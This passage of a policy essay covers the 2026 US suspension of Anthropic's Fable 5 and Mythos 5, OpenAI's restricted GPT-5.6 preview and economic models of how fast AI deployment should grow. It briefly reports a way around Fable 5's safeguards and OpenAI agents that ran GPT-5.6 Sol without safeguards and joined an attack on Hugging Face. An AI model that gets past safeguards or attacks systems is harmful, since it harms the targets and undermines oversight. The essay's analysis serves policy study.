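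| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone | |
| 26 June | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back | About 20 companies get a preview |
| 30 June | The government lifts its restrictions | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces a date for the public release |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the model to the public |

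The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it had to cut off everyone.

Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who gets access at a stage of a rollout. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept their access while foreign engineers who might have helped repair the safeguards lost theirs. The trusted-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run at least consider what a user intends to do.

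The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over such narrow weaknesses, almost all new releases would stop.

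Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known something they could not share. But without a stated reason, neither Anthropic nor anyone else could tell what the company needed to fix. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they used a fair and clear process set out in law.

The models came back in stages, with Mythos 5 returning first to a group of US organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Four days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic made four commitments to the government, including access and evaluation before release,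 according to GovCon Wire. These terms were negotiated with one company and did not establish which tests the next developer's model would have to pass.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) more delicately describes the customers as partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government".

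In the same post, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It went along with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to reach everyone else.

OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release. In its tests, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not complete a working attack on its own. The company acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. It wanted to use the preview to learn, among other things, how often the new safeguards blocked legitimate work.

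Twenty companies can provide useful evidence about whether the safeguards disrupt work. If the safeguards did so at one company in ten, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 would notice. But evidence about misuse had to come from testers, as it does in other trusted-access programmes. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to run automated test attacks before the preview, and planned to continue expert testing during it.

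The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Neither OpenAI nor the government announced a score or finding that would end the preview, so outsiders can't tell whether the model passed a test or the two sides finished talking.

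Choosing customers also did not restrict use inside OpenAI, where agents running GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards joined the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Was it licensing in practice?

The administration denies approving anything. A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described any tests and meetings as voluntary.

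On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect set up compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the opposite side of American politics, looked at the events together and reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), because the government decided which standards applied, who got early access and when the public could have a model. It described the action against Anthropic as a threat to any company that might refuse a later request.

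The critics' argument is stronger. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of a competitor losing its two best models, so it could hardly assume that refusing was safe. The arrangement was worse than licensing in one respect, because AI developers had to find out in private meetings what officials wanted, while driverless-car companies in California can read the conditions for their permits.

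According to the Center for American Progress, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that they were still refusing in early November. There is some justification for keeping the test classified, because publishing it might help developers train models to beat it or show attackers what to look for. There is much less reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a company can appeal.

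The Center for American Progress also warns of political abuse, where officials could, for example, let only one party use a new model before an election. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

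A new law would also settle whether the administration has the authority to create a permit system. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully do so without an existing law or a new one from Congress. That requirement offers limited protection, since existing export controls were enough to remove Fable 5 from the market for 18 days.

### Auditors before standards

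On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

In December, the White House announced the first deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

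The auditors will therefore start a month before they have standards to audit against. This gap does little harm if the standards arrive on time, and the auditors can use it to learn how each company works. They could also examine what happens inside the companies, which the GPT-5.6 process did not cover. But these deadlines do not make a model's release depend on the result of an audit. If an auditor finds in February that a company cannot monitor its agents, the deadlines will not require the company to delay its next model.

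### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a compulsory system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks and let outsiders test them. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

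The wait would delay a model's use inside the company, which most product rules don't cover. Staff could use the time to study the model before it started writing training code or testing its successors. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour, whereas a group with 90 days could watch long sessions and investigate anything odd.

A 90-day wait could be a large burden on AI companies. If a company built a much stronger model every six months, it would be unable to use each one for AI research for about half the time that model was its best. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "much stronger" than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

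A waiting period alone is a weak safeguard, because a model that looks alarming on day one could still be put to use on day 91. The rule would also need to specify which tests must be finished and which results would extend the wait. Amodei's outside testers could supply the evidence, and governments could act on it by using the power to block training, but someone would have to decide in advance which findings were serious enough to justify that.

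According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and long assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

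The charge applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Compulsory assessments could burden small companies if they applied to everyone, so lawmakers would need to limit them to the most capable models. The wait would set back the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to use for research. The delay would help them mainly if it also stopped their competitors from catching up, which depends on whether it covered developers in China and elsewhere.

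## How fast should a regulator let deployment grow?

California's 50,000 test miles are far too few to measure a death rate, and neither that number nor Amodei's wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days comes from a calculation of how fast use should grow. Several economists have attempted such a calculation. Waiting is better in some of their models and early use is better in others, mainly because the models differ in their assumptions about how dangers are discovered and whether a release can be undone.

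### If waiting reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that might one day cause a disaster. If it does, it keeps doing damage in every sector of the economy that can't stop using it. They assume that time alone shows whether a disaster is coming, however many sectors use the technology in the meantime. Let μ be the chance that one is coming. For as long as nothing happens, μ falls:

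*d*μ/*dt* = −λμ(1 − μ).

Here λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it were coming. If λ is 0.05, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. If μ starts at 20%, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without the disaster and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. In the simplest case, that means

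*N* − *O* > μλ*k* × [*O*/(*r* − *h*) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, *g* and *h* are the growth rates of those outputs, and *r* is the discount rate. The chance that the sector can't switch back is *k*, and *D* is the damage after a disaster as a multiple of *N*. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output that the sector could never return to. The second is the damage minus what the new technology still produces.

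In the paper's main example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, *r* is 4%, half the sectors can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology, provided no disaster has happened:

| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
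| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Everyone | After about 43 years | After about 59 years |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, because the tolerable level of damage is roughly proportional to 1/μ. When μ is already small, a slight further drop makes the technology worthwhile in many more sectors.

The better technology spreads more slowly after the first couple of decades. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so fast growth also makes the possible damage grow fast. A short delay also gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

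The table is unsuitable as a timetable for AI. Its pace is slow partly because the two technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters take a risk for almost no gain, whereas a coding agent already saves people hours. The pace is also slow because the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. If the average were two years, the same formula would have every sector using the slower-growing technology in under 12 years.

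The model is probably more useful for setting the order of adoption than the dates. Companies adopt too early when other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax delays every sector, but those that would bear the smallest losses themselves still adopt first, even if they do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can do better than no policy by letting low-damage sectors choose when to adopt and barring the rest until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it has little in common with the EU's supervised trials. A regulator of AI agents could similarly allow email drafting now and payments later.

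### If only use reveals it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that a technology's dangers come to light without anyone using it. Laboratory tests can find some faults, but harm that depends on how people respond to a product, such as students losing motivation, may appear only when many people use it, in which case a regulator learns very little by waiting.

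Gans's model has two periods. Suppose each is a year, both count equally, and the old version is worth zero. Each year that everyone has the new version brings society a gain of 1 if it is safe and a net loss of 4 if it is dangerous. With a 15% chance of danger, a year of full release is worth 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 on average.

If people can discover a danger only by using the system, Gans assumes that the chance of discovering it in the first year equals the share of people who have the new version. If the danger instead becomes apparent with time, we assume that chance is 70%, whatever the share. The regulator can choose the share each year, but can never reduce it if the release is irreversible.

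| What reveals danger | Can the regulator withdraw the version? | Best share in the first year | Average payoff over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | 100% | 1.10 |
| Use | No | 71% | 0.55 |
| Time | Yes | 100% | 0.92 |
| Time | No | 0% | 0.67 |

In the first row, a full release shows within a year whether the version is safe, and the regulator keeps it only if it is. This can justify a release with an expected loss in its first year. If the chance of danger were 30%, the first year would bring an average loss of 0.5. The second year would bring an average gain of 0.7, because the regulator would by then have withdrawn a dangerous version. A regulator who expected to learn nothing from the release would reject the same version.

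The second row is a compromise. If *x* is the first-year share, the average payoff is

0.25(1 + *x*) + 0.6*x*(1 − *x*).

The first part is what society would get if everyone received the version in the second year, whatever the first year showed. The second part is the harm the regulator avoids by halting the rollout when danger appears. The best share to release at first is somewhere between very small and full, because a tiny release rarely reveals the danger and a full release exposes everyone before the regulator can act.

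A first stage of 71% would still alarm most engineers. The figure assumes that releasing a system to a tenth of the users gives only a tenth of the chance of finding a problem, but many faults appear much sooner than that. Cloudflare's bad file, for example, would have crashed servers just as reliably if the company had sent it to only 1% of them.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a more flexible assumption, that a test on *n* users gives an answer with probability (*n*/κ)^*a*, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and *a* is less than 1. When *a* is 0.1, a test on a tenth of κ has a 79% chance of giving an answer. Using this curve in the second row, with κ equal to the whole population, lowers the best first-year share from 71% to about 17% and raises the average payoff from 0.55 to 0.71.

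That is a strong argument for small first stages when faults are common, but not when they are rare. If a failure happens once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing it in a small trial is almost proportional to the number of tasks, which is close to Gans's original assumption. A regulator can't easily learn about such failures from use, and has to rely more on near misses, expert attacks and limits on what the system may do.

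### Who should choose the size of the test?

An unregulated company would release too much too soon because it bears only part of the harm. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the company is also more optimistic than the regulator. It may still run a trial when the risk to itself is high enough, but it chooses a larger trial than society would want and is more willing to go ahead afterwards.

One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that this liability is enough on its own if a developer can always pay in full. Developers usually can't. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has.

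Requiring approval before release also fell short in that version, because developers still had a reason to create systems that were too risky. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even for companies that could not pay for all the damage they caused. This is because a test can show a developer that damage it thought unlikely is in fact likely, and liability means it should expect to pay for that damage. If the developer learns that a release will cause more damage than it earns in revenue, it can expect no profit, even if the law caps its payment at that revenue.

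The 2026 version lets the developer and regulator disagree about the risk, and it reaches a different recommendation. If a developer puts the chance of danger at 1% and the regulator puts it at 15%, the developer expects to pay much less in damages than the regulator does and goes ahead too readily. The regulator could correct for this with a higher tax in advance, but it would have to know what the developer really believes, and every developer would have a reason to sound worried if more optimistic developers were taxed more.

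Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limiting the scale of deployment instead of using prices to control it. When uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the size of the first trial, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. Neither step requires the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. In their model, this two-step rule produces the best possible outcome.

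However, they measure that outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer was right that the danger was only 1%, the rule could needlessly hold back a good product. Approval looks perfect partly because the model assumes the regulator's judgment is correct. The argument for approval is stronger when outside evidence supports the regulator than when the two parties only have different hunches.

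They also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a developer restricting release to learn about risks, but the example is imperfect because a main purpose was to give defenders a head start.

### When a clean record makes a company too bold

A developer usually learns things about its product that the regulator never sees. This extra knowledge can lead to worse decisions when the developer bears only part of the harm.

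Suppose society and the developer each gain 1 from a full release if the version is safe, but society loses 4 and the developer loses 1 if it is dangerous. The developer will release the version if the chance of danger is below 50%, but society would want it released only if that chance is below 20%. If the chance is 60%, both prefer to hold back.

Now suppose the developer runs a private test that catches half of dangerous versions and never rejects a safe one. If a version passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 60% to 43%, and the developer releases it. Averaged over both test results, society loses 0.8, whereas it would have lost nothing if the developer had not run the test.

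In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this weak optimism. The clean result is evidence of safety, enough to persuade the developer to release the system but not enough to persuade anyone who would bear the full harm. In this example, a pass would justify release only if the test caught more than five sixths of dangerous versions.

In this model, the developer chooses a scale *l*, such as the number of users, which it can increase but never reduce. It learns as *l* grows and always wants at least as large a scale as the regulator would want with the same beliefs. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or whether it will learn anything. *U*(*l*) and *V*(*l*) are the average payoffs to the developer and to society at scale *l*, given the beliefs the developer and regulator share at the start. The regulator announces a charge for every possible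 scale, and an infinite charge amounts to a ban. Counting the charge as income, the regulator seeks the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the developer learns, which is a maximin rule.

Their first theorem shows that a very simple policy gives the best guarantee. The developer pays one fixed charge and may then grow freely up to a hard quota, *L*\*. The quota is the scale that maximises

*U*(*l*) − *U*(0) + *V*(*l*),

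and the charge is *U*(*L*\*) − *U*(0), the developer's whole expected gain from growing to the quota. The proof has three steps:

1. The developer might learn nothing. In that case, no policy can give the regulator more than the combined expected gain of society and the developer, because the developer would refuse to take part at a loss. This sets a ceiling on any guarantee.
2. If the developer learns something alarming, it stops before the quota. The charge is the same at every scale, so it doesn't affect this choice. The regulator is the more cautious of the two and would want to stop as well, so early stopping can only help.
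3. If the developer stays optimistic, it stops at the quota. Its beliefs may rise or fall, but on average they must equal the starting belief. The regulator's average payoff therefore can't fall below what it would get if the developer learned nothing.

Under this policy, the worst case is a developer that learns nothing, and even then the regulator reaches the ceiling.

A tax on each additional user can fail badly by comparison, because a sufficiently optimistic developer will pay it and keep growing. The second theorem identifies the worst way for a developer to learn under many such policies. The developer gets no news at first, and then bad news becomes possible at a rate just high enough that a developer who hears none stays willing to continue. Products whose failures are rare and enormous produce this pattern, since each month without a failure is mildly reassuring. In some of the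 paper's examples, society's loss has no limit. A tax that rises steeply enough can also prevent runaway growth, but only by acting like a quota.

With a fixed charge, the formula can set a quota at which society expects to gain nothing from the deployment itself. Suppose the developer expects a gain of 0.4 for every million users. Society's expected gain from *l* million users is 0.4*l* − 0.4*l*², because the damage from a dangerous product grows with the square of its scale. The formula gives a quota of a million users and a charge of 0.4. At that scale, society's expected gain is zero, and the regulator's entire payoff is the money from the charge.

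If the regulator cared only about society's gain, it would choose half a million users. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that revenue may matter much less than harm and that the regulator can give revenue less weight. A government that adopted their quota without collecting the charge would allow twice as many users as is best for society.

The regulator also has to estimate the developer's expected profit, since too high a charge would drive the developer away. If the regulator knows only a range of possible profits, a fixed charge and a quota still give the best guarantee, but it must base both on the least favourable case in that range, which makes the charge smaller.

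The quota has been fixed so far, but the third theorem covers the case where it changes as the regulator learns. The quota should rise or fall with the regulator's own beliefs, not the developer's private ones, because the developer would always like a larger quota. A company's claim that its private tests went well is therefore no reason to raise the quota unless the regulator can check the results.

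### Limiting growth in each period

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model information that grows with both the scale of use and the passage of time. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a product and enough months have passed. The two kinds of information may also depend on each other. For example, a later discovery can change what an early complaint seems to mean.

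The developer again knows at least as much as the regulator and can never reduce the scale of deployment. It may also care less about society's losses or more about society's gains, and the regulator doesn't know by how much. This time, the regulator counts only society's payoff, not revenue.

An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of deployment in each period. The developer pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the product if it controlled the company and had only its own information. It updates the cap as evidence arrives.

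Return to the version with a 15% chance of danger, a yearly gain of 1 and a yearly loss of 4, and suppose the release is irreversible. If nobody uses the version, the first year still has a 50% chance of revealing a danger. Releasing it to a share *x* raises that chance to 0.5 + 0.5*x*. The average payoff over two years is then

0.25(1 + *x*) + 0.3(1 − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* is about 42%. The regulator should cap the release at 42% in the first year. If nothing goes wrong, the chance of danger falls to about 5%, and the cap rises to 100%. If danger appears, the cap stays at 42%, because the regulator can't take the version away from those who have it.

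This plan is worth 0.60 on average, compared with 0.50 for releasing to everyone immediately and 0.55 for waiting a year with no users. A developer that lost only 1 from a dangerous version would release to everyone immediately if the regulator let it.

The paper's first theorem shows that the speed limit gives the best worst-case average across everything the developer might know or want. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than direct control, which averages 0.60 in this example, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The rest of the proof shows that the developer's private knowledge can't lower the average below 0.60 under the speed limit.

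- A developer that discovers a serious danger stops early, and society avoids the loss.
- A developer that puts the danger at 40% still wants everyone to have the version, but the cap holds it to 42%.
- A developer that knows the version is safe also has to stop at 42%. The other 58% of people miss a year's benefit, but the regulator's plan already allowed for that.

Developers may also go slowly because they hope to learn more before taking an irreversible step. This case is the hardest part of the proof. Since the developer is more eager to expand than society is, any delay that seems worthwhile to the developer is at least as worthwhile to society.

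The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Suppose it threatens to freeze the version at 42% forever unless the developer hands over its private test results. The developer refuses, the year passes without incident, and the chance of danger is now 5%. The regulator would do better to lift the cap anyway, and a developer that expects this can ignore the threat.

A policy is time-consistent if, at every point, no other plan for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for technologies with a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee when learning and preferences are unknown.

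Any rival policy with the same guarantee must set the same caps and must not make the developer pay, on balance, for growing to them. It could still differ by offering better terms to a developer that keeps growing. But those terms might tempt a worried developer to carry on, so the regulator would later want to remove them, leaving only the caps.

This result is useful for governments, whose commitments often last only until the next election. A new administration with the same goal and evidence would have no reason to abandon the plan, though one that judged the danger differently might.

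Slower growth also gives people time to repair problems, for example through safety research or new laws. The speed-limit results still hold when a dangerous technology can become safe over time, even if repairs are harder at a large scale. Gans adds that when use reveals harm and the regulator can withdraw the technology, better repairs weaken the case for releasing a product quickly to learn about it, because a regulator that can limit the damage has less need to discover it early.

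### How much rests on the starting belief?

In both papers by Koh and Sanguanmoo, the worst case concerns what the developer knows and, in the speed-limit model, what the developer wants, rather than the worst the technology might do. The regulator still has to estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous, and the policy can be extremely sensitive to that estimate.

In the two-year example, the best first-year cap is 100% if the chance of danger is 11%, 42% if it is 15%, and zero if it is 20%. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart for a component that few people have tested. Manski's minimax-regret formula doesn't need a probability, so it would give the version to a fifth of users in all three cases, but it ignores what the regulator might learn later.

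These two papers also assume that the regulator and the developer start with the same belief. Guerreiro and colleagues treat disagreement as a central problem, which seems right given the arguments between Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5.

Limiting how fast deployment grows is useful only if the regulator expects to learn something in the meantime. If it could learn nothing more from time or use, it should allow a full release immediately when the chance of danger is 15%, and never allow one when it is 21%. A regulator that caps a product's growth therefore needs incident reports, usage figures and staff who can interpret them.

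Years without significant harm can also mislead regulators. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack shows that a clean record is weak evidence about systems with new abilities, though it doesn't prove that a pause would have been right in 2023.

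### Can a regulator enforce the cap?

In the models, scale is a single number that the regulator can see and control. For an agent, that number would have to combine users, actions and permissions. A cap on users alone would allow a company to double the number of actions each agent takes, or to give agents permission to make payments. It also wouldn't have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents had no users.

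A regulator could use several caps instead of one. The cap on drafting emails might rise quickly while the cap on unsupervised payments stays near zero. Each cap would need its own evidence, and the company would have to report internal as well as external use.

Whether growth can be reversed also varies between products. A company can withdraw an agent that runs on its own computers, as Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways, so a regulator can let such a product grow faster. But the company can't recall published weights or undo a payment to a thief. Speed limits that assume growth is irreversible are probably too strict for many hosted services, but they suit decisions about publishing a dangerous model's weights.

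A staged rollout can be useful even if the first thousand users can never give up the product, because the regulator can use what happens to them to protect the next million. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for staged rollouts, when they treat irreversibility as an extreme case in which a trial has no value and the regulator must simply allow or forbid the release.

None of these models includes competition between developers. If ten companies each have a cap of a million users, up to ten million people could be using products with the same flaw, which is more likely if the companies build on the same AI model. The regulator would have to limit the total number of users and divide it among the companies, perhaps by auction, and established companies would lobby for the largest shares.

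Foreign products also weaken a national cap. Suppose a country limits a product to 42% of its people, and a third of the rest use an equally risky product from abroad. About 61% of the population is then exposed, but the regulator gets reports on only the 42%. The country has given up some of the benefit of its own companies' products and has less control over the risk than the cap suggests. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose model covers one developer in one country, conclude that governments need to cooperate when harm crosses borders. Without cooperation, a regulator can still enforce a strict cap on products that need local permission, such as robotaxis, but it will struggle to do so for software that anyone can download.
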